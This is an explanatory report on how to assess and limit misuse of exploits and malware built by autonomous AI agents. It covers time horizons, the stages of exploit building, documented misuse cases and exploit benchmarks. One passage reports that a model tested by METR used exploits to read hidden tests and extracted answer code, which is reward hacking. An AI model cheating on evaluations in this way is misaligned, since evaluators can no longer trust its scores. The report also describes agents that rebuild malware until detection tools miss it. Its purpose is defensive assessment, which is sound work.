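# Assessing and limiting the misuse of exploits and software tools built by autonomous AI

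## What an exploit is, and what long autonomous coding changes

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to get a result the software's owner forbids, such as reading a private file or taking over the machine. If a vulnerability is a fault in the design of a lock, an exploit is a tool made to open every lock of that design. Writing exploits has long been the work of a small number of specialists, who could spend weeks on one. AI models can now write and run code for hours with little supervision, and some of them can do much of the specialists' work. Companies, governments and outside testers therefore have to judge how much harm these models could help people do and how to limit it.

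NIST, the US standards agency, defines "vulnerability" broadly enough to include weak security procedures and internal controls, but the narrower sense of a flaw in software is more useful for judging what an AI model can build. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix but can still be exploited on machines that nobody has updated. The delay between the fix and the update is called the patch gap, and attackers do much of their damage during this time. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since anyone can compare the software before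 and after the fix to see where the flaw was.

Counts of zero-days depend on how the term is defined. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) includes only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 of these in 2025. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, uses the term for any previously undiscovered vulnerability, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and reports thousands that Anthropic rates high or critical. The two counts aren't comparable, because Google's includes only vulnerabilities whose exploitation was detected.

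Attackers most often want arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. It was the most common aim of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier and colleagues tracked. On a modern system, a single flaw is seldom enough to achieve this. A web browser, for instance, runs a page's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off space with few rights, and escaping it usually takes an exploit chain, which is several exploits combined to defeat layered defences. Some of the phone exploit chains that researchers uncovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities.

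A malware framework is a modular body of malicious software that intruders use to control and extend break-ins, and it need not contain any exploits. Writing a framework is mostly ordinary software engineering on a large codebase whose parts have to work together, so a coding agent could be quite useful for it even if the agent is poor at finding vulnerabilities.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"). For example, if a programmer asks an agent to port an old program to a new language, the agent plans the work, writes a file, runs it, reads the error message and revises the file. It repeats these steps until the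 tests pass or the budget runs out.

Security work uses the same loop. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a short prompt asking it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model typically reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and adds debugging output where the result is unclear. It finishes by either reporting that there is no bug or describing a bug and how to reproduce it. The researchers first asked the model to rank the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then ran many copies at once, each on a different file. Another copy then read the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

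That harness is simple, but harnesses do affect results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared agents on a public set of software engineering problems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models in the best outside harnesses reliably beat the best models in a minimal one, by almost 40% in average success rate when the gap was widest, in late 2024. The gap had narrowed in AISI's latest tests, which covered models up to October 2025. A test score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and an attacker with a better harness than the tester's may get more out of the same model.

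### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual yardstick for autonomous work is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

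$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often read it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

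In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The figure is therefore an uncertain lower bound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the growth rate barely changes under different treatments of the human completion times, but that a plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, an estimate of 16 hours could correspond to a true horizon of 7 hours or 37 hours.

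A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can score, and agents do worse when the job is messy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that take four to eight. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data prove METR's chart badly misleads about current abilities, which seems too strong as a general verdict because the two sets of tasks differ in kind. The difference seems to lie in how much judgement a task needs. When METR extended its suite in November 2026, models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to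 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How far this weakness applies to exploits depends on how much of the work a program can check, which varies by stage.

### From a flaw to an attack

Building an exploit starts with finding a flaw. Human researchers read the code where outside data enters, or run a fuzzer, a program that feeds the target millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Few people had the patience and the sense of where programmers make mistakes that this work required. For errors in how a program handles memory, automatic checking is almost perfect, because a tool called AddressSanitizer reports the error as it happens. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Claude model had found, and all of them were real. Design flaws trigger no such report, because the software is behaving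 as its makers intended. Charrier and colleagues note that this makes the flaws harder for the makers to detect.

For an n-day, the patch shows where the vulnerability is. But many vendors publish only compiled programs, so someone has to reverse engineer the machine code to work out what changed and why. Xiao and colleagues regard the shortage of people who can do this as the historical bottleneck in n-day attacks. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

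The next product is a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw on demand, usually by crashing the program. Its author has to understand which conditions lead to the faulty code. In their Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues check this step by running the input against two builds, one from before the fix and one with it. The input passes only if it crashes the old build and not the new one, which rules out a crash caused by some other bug. Turning a proof of concept into an attack takes more work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

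Getting from a crash to control took the deepest expertise, often years spent on the internals of one browser engine or operating system. The exploit writer turns the flaw into primitives, which are reliable abilities such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory, and combines them to defeat the target's defences. This stage is the hardest, but a program can easily check the result. ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divides the stage into 16 capabilities and verifies each one with a program. For the Firefox engine, Xiao and colleagues placed a random secret in a file that the sandbox cannot reach. An exploit counted if it read the secret on the vulnerable build and failed to on the patched one. Their Windows test judged a whole exploit chain by whether it gave an account with few rights full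 control of the system. Claude Mythos Preview has passed checks of all these kinds without human help.

Reliability also matters, because an attacker may get only one attempt, and an exploit that works one time in five can be of little use. Testers can measure reliability by running the exploit repeatedly, each time on a fresh machine.

The last stage is use against a target. Someone has to find victims who run the vulnerable version, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and then, often with a malware framework, stay inside the network and spread. Xiao and colleagues say that this work remains after the exploit exists and that it takes time and resources. It requires an operator who can judge an unfamiliar network and how its defenders will react. A test that uses two builds and a secret file cannot measure that skill. A cyber range, which is a simulated network, lets testers see whether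 an agent reaches a set goal, but how well it reproduces live defenders is limited by what its builders can simulate.

Besides helping the tester keep score, automatic checks give the agent error messages to revise against. They also allow reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success and has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The stages from proof of concept to working chain can be checked automatically, but the final stage mostly cannot. The low success rates on OpenAI's research tasks are therefore probably a poor guide to exploit building and a better one to running a campaign. If so, long autonomous coding removes the need for a scarce expert in the middle of the process and leaves more of the human work at the end.

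### Dual use

Defenders write exploits as well. A working exploit proves to a sceptical maintainer that a flaw is real, and running it again after the repair shows whether the fix holds. In the Firefox experiment, Mozilla's patches came with regression tests, which maintainers write to make sure an old bug stays fixed. Xiao and colleagues removed these tests before giving the patches to the model, presumably because a test that exercises the flaw would have given away part of the answer. The same file can help someone repair software or attack it. This is a clear case of dual use, meaning that one capability serves both harmless and harmful ends.

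Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy that also made the model better at patching. If this account, which is the developer's own, is right, a company cannot easily keep the repair skill and leave out the attack skill. They cite fuzzers as a hopeful precedent. People worried that attackers would use fuzzers, and attackers did, but defenders now routinely use them to secure open-source software. They expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but grant that attackers could have the advantage first. Fuzzing is a real precedent, but that change took years, and a patch gap of weeks does not give defenders that much time.

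An assessor can therefore judge very little from an exploit's code. Who holds the exploit and whether users have updated matter more. Sending an exploit privately to a maintainer before a fix exists is a service, but the same file is a threat if an outsider has it during the patch gap, when a fix has been released but many users have not installed it.

### Misuse and unrequested harm

Misuse of a model and misuse of software that a model built earlier call for different safeguards, though public discussion tends to treat them as the same problem. If a person asks a model to build an exploit against a company's server, for example, the model's developer can still act by training the model to refuse or by closing the account. An exploit that already exists may have come from a defender's test or an old project. It runs without any model, so a model's refusal can't stop it, but careful storage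 and fast patching can help. An assessment that covers only live requests to a model will miss these existing exploits.

In the remaining situation, an agent does harm nobody asked for. This raises separate questions about control over AI systems, but it also interferes with testing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness, and concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. Because an agent that is good at exploits can use them to cheat on the test, graders have to look for tampering as well as success. Xiao and colleagues therefore had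 another model read the transcripts and rerun the Windows exploits.

### The order of an assessment

An assessor begins by listing misuse scenarios, specifying who would attack whom, with what software, and at which of the stages a model would help. The assessor uses this list to choose what to test. The first tests cover exploit building, and later ones use longer runs and larger budgets, because a well-funded attacker would keep working past the point where a short test ends. Success in a test doesn't establish harm, so the assessor then estimates uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with whatever else is available. A model may help a team that already employs exploit writers work faster, while it gives a lone criminal an ability he never had.

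Assessors need that estimate before they can compare the risk with the thresholds that developers have set for themselves. The comparison guides the choice of safeguards, which range from refusals and the monitoring of long tasks to limits on who gets the full capability. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. Testing on real software also turns up real flaws, so the assessor needs a way to store them safely and report them to the software's makers before the first run starts.

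## Listing the misuse scenarios, with the cases on record

A misuse scenario describes one way that someone could do harm with software an AI model helped to build. It should specify the actor, the kind of output, the route to the model and the target. For example, a criminal of average coding skill (actor) wants a working exploit for a flaw that a vendor fixed last week (output). He pays for an ordinary account with an AI company (route) and plans to attack small firms that have not installed the fix (target). "Hackers use AI to write malware" is too vague to test, since it covers both a beginner who wants a password stealer and a spy agency that maintains its own toolkit.

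Each part of a scenario informs a later decision. The actor's skill sets the baseline for uplift, because an expert could have written some of the software anyway. The output determines what the tester should ask the model for, since a test of exploit writing reveals little about whether the model can build a malware framework. The target determines how much damage a successful attack does. The route determines which safeguards can work. An AI company can close a customer's account, but it cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, on their own computer. Some attackers steal access instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an activist who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a model.

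Real cases help an assessor decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. A useful record of each case includes how investigators knew that AI was involved and what people still did themselves. The best evidence comes from files that attackers left exposed on their own servers and from AI companies' records of activity on their services. Without either, analysts have to infer AI's role from the style of the code or the speed of the attack, which are much weaker evidence.

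These are the five scenarios with the most evidence behind them:

| Scenario | Actor | Output | Route to the model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone developer builds a large tool | Experienced malware author | Malware framework | Commercial coding assistant | Cloud servers |
| Criminals exploit an unknown flaw | Criminal group or activist | Zero-day exploit | Any capable model, perhaps with stolen keys | Many sites that run the same software |
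| A pipeline turns patches into exploits | Criminal with an automated server | N-day exploits | Several models, commercial and local | Anyone slow to update |
| A team keeps malicious tools working | Espionage group | Rebuilt malware and a stock of exploits | Accounts with an AI company | Governments and defence firms |
| Attackers run public security-testing tools | Criminals and spies of varied skill | Break-ins by ready-made agents | Whatever model the tool connects to | Organisations with known weaknesses |

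### A lone developer builds a large tool

VoidLink is a malware framework for cloud servers. Researchers at the security company Check Point first thought a well-funded team had built it, because it was modular, stable and good at hiding. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) explains why they changed their minds. The developer had left a directory on his server open to the internet, and it contained planning documents, source code and test results.

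The files suggest that work began in late November 2025 with TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding assistant. The developer gave the assistant a small existing codebase and a file of design notes, which it turned into a development plan for three teams, with schedules, coding standards and completion criteria for each piece. An agent then worked through the plan in stages. The earliest planning document is dated 27 November, and a test report dated 4 December describes a working framework of more than 88,000 lines.

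The evidence that AI wrote most of this code is strong. TRAE automatically saves parts of a user's instructions in helper files, and the developer had copied those files to the server along with the code. The code also followed the written standards so closely that Check Point had little doubt about where it came from. When the researchers gave the leaked documents to the ordinary version of the same assistant, it produced code similar to VoidLink's in structure and content.

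The comparison between one week of work and a 30-week plan is less reliable. Check Point gives the plan's length as 20 weeks in one place, 30 in another and more than 30 in a third. More importantly, an AI model wrote the plan for teams that probably never existed, so the plan's length can't show how much time AI saved. Line counts are also a poor measure of achievement, since a model can write far more code than a task needs. The dated files support the narrower but still worrying conclusion that one person probably got a large, working malware framework in about a week.

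That person chose the design, supplied the starting code and, in Check Point's reconstruction of the method, did the testing and integration and refined the specifications between stages. Check Point contrasts him with the inexperienced criminals behind most earlier AI-written malware. It also says that VoidLink was not an AI-orchestrated attack, and it names no victims. For an assessor, the case mainly supports a scenario in which a skilled author does the work of a team, and it offers little evidence about what a novice could build.

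### Criminals exploit an unknown flaw

On 11 May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminals were planning together to use the exploit against many victims at once. The exploit let them skip the second step of a login, such as a code from a phone, on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. They still needed a valid username and password for each victim, which would have limited the damage. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

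GTIG had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model. It doesn't believe they used Gemini, Google's own model, and names no other. It inferred AI's role from the script, which had a tidy, textbook-like layout, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model seems to have made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

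GTIG has high confidence that AI helped with both steps, partly because of the kind of flaw involved. A developer had made a logic error by building in an exception that trusted something it should not have. Fuzzers usually miss such errors, but language models can read code and notice that two parts contradict each other. This makes the claim plausible, although human reviewers also find logic errors.

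A less famous case has better evidence and actual victims. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. Anthropic reports that the exploit created an administrator account without valid credentials on at least four sites. The company could follow the work because it happened on its own service, but its report does not make clear whether Claude or the activist first noticed the flaw. The exploit was part of the same campaign that ran on stolen keys, in which the activist targeted political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked.

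The two cases suggest that this scenario should include actors outside organised crime. Someone with a political motive and no apparent team used a previously unknown flaw on real victims, while the criminals GTIG watched may never have launched their attack.

### A pipeline turns patches into exploits

Software that reads every new patch and writes an exploit for the flaw the patch fixes would give attackers a steady supply. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November 2026) describes such a system, called exploit_agent, which GTIG found on a server that its operator had left exposed.

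Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that exploit_agent connects to several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, GTIG senior analyst Kelli Vanderlee called it the first example GTIG had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence from finding a vulnerability to breaking in.

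The server's files are good evidence of what the operator was trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what the system achieved. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the keys for the AI models as keys for an exploit_agent "pilot". Data about victims pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. However, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent*, a summary in a Vietnamese newspaper, notes that Google did not establish how many victims there were or who ran the server. Nor did Google show that all the stolen data on the server came from exploit_agent. The server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked sites, so the operator had other ways to get that data.

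Press coverage of the same Google report differs on how much autonomy Google found. TechRadar's headline was *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, while Infosecurity Magazine's was *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The most likely explanation is that they mean different things by an attack. The system automated the work from patch to launched exploit, which leaves out much of a full campaign. GTIG expects sophisticated attacks that are autonomous throughout to appear within three to six months.

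GTIG had already drawn this distinction in September. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed their own errors without help. Even so, GTIG said at the time that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines on real targets. When a threat report calls an attack "autonomous", it is therefore worth checking which stages the word covers.

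The attacks on PaperCut, a print-management program, suggest how much damage such a pipeline could do. Attackers combined two flaws to run commands on a server without logging in. TechRadar cites GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning and attacks, as finding that one campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker took control of a network's user accounts within minutes of first getting in.

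AI's role in this campaign is uncertain. TechRadar says that the attacker "likely" used AI tools to build and test the exploits and draw up a list of targets. Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* says without qualification that attackers used language models to work out the flaws from the patches. Network Security Magazine also puts the attacks in September 2026, while TechRadar and Information Age put them in August. August seems better supported, because two outlets agree on it and one of them interviewed a GTIG analyst.

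An earlier case shows more clearly what people do once a pipeline works. In April 2026 The DFIR Report, which publishes analyses of break-ins, described an exposed server in *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026). The server's operator had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another agent program, OpenClaw, to support attacks through a single known flaw. The system scanned millions of targets and logged more than 900 successful exploits. It also scored the results, sent alerts and collected passwords and keys automatically. The operator then had to sort through the access and check the stolen data. With 900 break-ins to choose from, the operator was probably short of time, so an assessor who counts successful exploits will overestimate how many victims suffer serious harm.

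### A team keeps malicious tools working

Once security products can detect a piece of malware, its developers have to rewrite it, and the effort this takes has long been one of the defenders' advantages. Anthropic describes a spy group that used AI for much of this rewriting. The company calls the group GTG-20006 and says its activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group.

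GTG-20006's toolkit included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones and a program that stole passwords from browsers. Agents checked whether security products had detected any of the tools. If a product had, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and retested it until nothing detected it. The group then put the new version on servers ready for live attacks. Other automated jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

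The human operator mainly revised the agents' written instructions and made each targeting decision. Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in drone makers. The group stole the development kit for one drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

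Secondary accounts say the rebuild loop ran for 130 days, but Anthropic's written case study gives no duration, so an assessor should not rely on that number. The company argues that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders, but it qualifies its strongest claim, saying that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". Judging how far that is true in practice would require knowing how many rebuilds succeeded and how long each version went undetected.

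Anthropic's report also covers GTG-10007, an espionage group that used AI to maintain a supply of exploits. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified only two of its several operators as undergraduates, both at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case only weakly supports Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because at least one of the students had already trained for the work.

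The group's agents took apart the software of network and security appliances, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in a lab. They revised each exploit until it worked, then added it to a private collection. The system saved its notes between sessions, so the research could continue while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a model's bug reports can be wrong. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own lab and built working exploits for several families of appliances. Anthropic also saw attempts to use exploits on government organisations' appliances.

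Here too, the operators took part in intrusions once an exploit or a stolen password had provided access. They also maintained the workflows and read the output. The group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide, but its members worked hands-on only against victims in China. Anthropic banned the accounts, which cut off that route to the model, but it could not take back the exploits in the group's private collection. In this scenario, if misuse is detected a month late, the attacker may already have most of what he wanted.

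### Attackers run public security-testing tools

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Developers have built AI agents for this job and published them as open-source software, so attackers can download them too. This scenario requires the least skill because the attacker doesn't have to build anything.

Officials have worried most about ARTEX, a tool that directs smaller agents to scan a target, break in, gain more access rights and move through the network, adjusting their plans to what they find. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims included South Korean financial institutions. GTIG lists similar tools, including CAIRN,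 CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have both tried such tools.

These frameworks leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, so investigators can often tell when an attacker has used one. GTIG says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They are good at exploiting simple vulnerabilities and known weaknesses, but a defender who watches for unusual activity has a reasonable chance of noticing them. On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had already published advice on defending against such tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026).

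The traces can include the attacker's whole workspace. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, discovered one campaign because the agent had started a file server in its home directory. They found in the session logs that the agent was an open-source program called Hermes Agent, running mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded published exploit code and tried it on targets. An American AI company could not have stopped the attack by refusing requests, because the agent did not depend on an American model to carry it out.

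Human involvement varies a good deal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who listed what to attack for each target and let agents do the testing. Some agents tested web applications and exploited the flaws they found without supervision. In one campaign, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach that model failed, although some attacks on companies in the AI industry yielded keys to existing models.

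Assessors can test this scenario more directly than the others, because they can download the same frameworks and connect the model to them. Doing so also reduces the risk of testing the model in a weaker harness than attackers use.

### How far to trust the record

Most of these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Check Point and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product alongside the November findings, and Google advertises Mandiant's services beside the guidance on ARTEX. Anthropic sells the model that the attackers used and benefits if readers believe that the company catches attackers. These interests are a reason to trust dated files and counted victims more than talk of a new era, though they don't make the facts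 wrong. The FBI has nothing to sell, so its alert is useful support for the ARTEX case.

The way cases come to light skews the record more than the companies' motives do. VoidLink, exploit_agent, the Bissa scanner and Unit 42's campaign all became public because a person or an agent left files exposed. More careful attackers may be doing the same things undetected, a possibility Check Point Research raises about malware frameworks. Noisy tools are also easier to catch. The record therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers, and nobody can calculate from it how common AI-built attacks are.

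Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical of misuse. Its study of 832 banned accounts depends less on a few striking cases, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own service. The study's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often misuse goes undetected, or what people do with other companies' models and with open-weight ones.

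In March 2026, Mandiant judged that the breaches of 2025 were not the direct result of AI. This judgement helps balance the cases listed here, because a firm that responds to break-ins sees many that have nothing to do with AI, and a collection of AI cases leaves those out. However, most of the cases described here happened after 2025.

The later evidence still supports part of Mandiant's caution. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic likewise found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. It adds that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it saw. Ranking scenarios by how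 little human help they need would therefore put some of the worst cases near the bottom.

Broader counts of attacks don't show how much AI has contributed, because they don't separate out the exploits a model helped to write. GTIG found that attackers used 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, against an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security. August was unusual even for 2026, when the monthly average was 11 according to TechRadar. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, though better detection could also account for some of it.

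The record may understate the danger. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and credits its safeguards for this. All the cyber cases in its report involved weaker models. If the company is right, the cases show what attackers did with models that were easier for them to use, and are a poor guide to what they would do with a stronger model that lacked those safeguards.

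An assessor should keep a plausible scenario on the list even when nobody has confirmed a case. In September 2026, GTIG had not seen a fully autonomous pipeline used on a real target. An assessor who dropped the patch-to-exploit scenario for that reason would have had to restore it in November, and a model assessed in between would have been released without the relevant test.

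## Testing whether a model can build working exploits

The pipeline that turns patches into exploits is probably the easiest of the five scenarios to recreate in a laboratory. A tester takes a flaw that the vendor has fixed, sets up a machine that still runs the old version, and asks an agent to build an exploit. Repeating this over dozens or hundreds of flaws gives a success rate. But two teams can get very different rates for the same model, depending on which flaws they choose, what they tell the model, which of the target's defences they leave on, what they accept as success, and how hard they work to get the model's best performance.

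### Old flaws or new ones

Known flaws are convenient because testers can give every model the same set and already know the flaws are real. The drawback is contamination, where a model's training data included the test material or its answers, so the score partly measures memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to exploit some old vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

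Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody has described. Tests on zero-days are harder to compare because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

Anthropic also runs a regular test on current open-source software. Its models get one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand projects, and the testers grade the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). The highest level Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached was 3, once each. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and took full control of ten fully patched targets. Even a success rate of ten in 7,000, or about 0.14%, is dangerous because an attacker can discard the failures and use the ten exploits that work.

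A compromise is to use flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that the n-day study by Xiao and colleagues did this with Firefox and Windows flaws disclosed in January and February 2026. Cheng and colleagues did the same for smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, using 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview reproduced attacks on all 12 targets and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. However, few suitable flaws exist at any moment, and a set that is new to one model may be in the training data of its successor.

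### What the model is told

Tests can start the model at different stages of building an exploit. In ExploitBench, the model gets the patch, the source code, builds from before and after the fix, and a short description of the flaw, but no input that triggers it. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, provides a description and a triggering input but withholds the patch by default.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, measured how much the information an agent starts with affects its ability to build exploits. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, came out in September 2026 and has 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires the agent to demonstrate one specific ability, such as writing a tester-chosen value to a tester-chosen place in memory. A program that the agent cannot access then checks whether it succeeded.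 Every model tried each task twice, once with only the flaw's description and patch and once with a working proof of concept as well.

The best combination was Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Without the proof of concept, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. With the proof of concept, it solved 23 and 8, roughly doubling the total from 15 to 31 of 45. Finding the trigger wasn't the only obstacle, since without the proof of concept it triggered a fault on 21 of the Linux tasks but turned only 14 of those faults into the required ability.

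An assessor should start the model with what an attacker would have in the scenario being assessed. An attacker who works in the patch gap has the patch and can often download a proof of concept, so the higher figure is the relevant one. The gap between the Linux and Windows results is weak evidence about which system is safer, because the tasks, tools and access to source code all differed. Jang and colleagues tested no model stronger than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so KEX-bench is more useful as a guide to test design than as a measure of current ability.

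### Which defences are on

For Anthropic's best-known result, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla had fixed in the next version. The model built working exploits 181 times, whereas Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The exploits would not have been enough to take over the computer of someone who opened a web page, because the target was a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that runs a page's code, without the browser's process sandbox or other layers of protection.

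The benchmark made five attempts at each of 50 crashes, and 181 is the number of those 250 attempts that produced an exploit (72%), not the number of distinct flaws. The figure for Opus 4.6 came from earlier, less formal trials, but the difference between the two models is far too large for the change in set-up to explain.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities, giving each agent one attempt of up to two hours at each, with standard defences off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54, while no other model succeeded on more than 15. The researchers then re-ran the successful tasks with the defences on to see how this affected the scores.

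| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 browser engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

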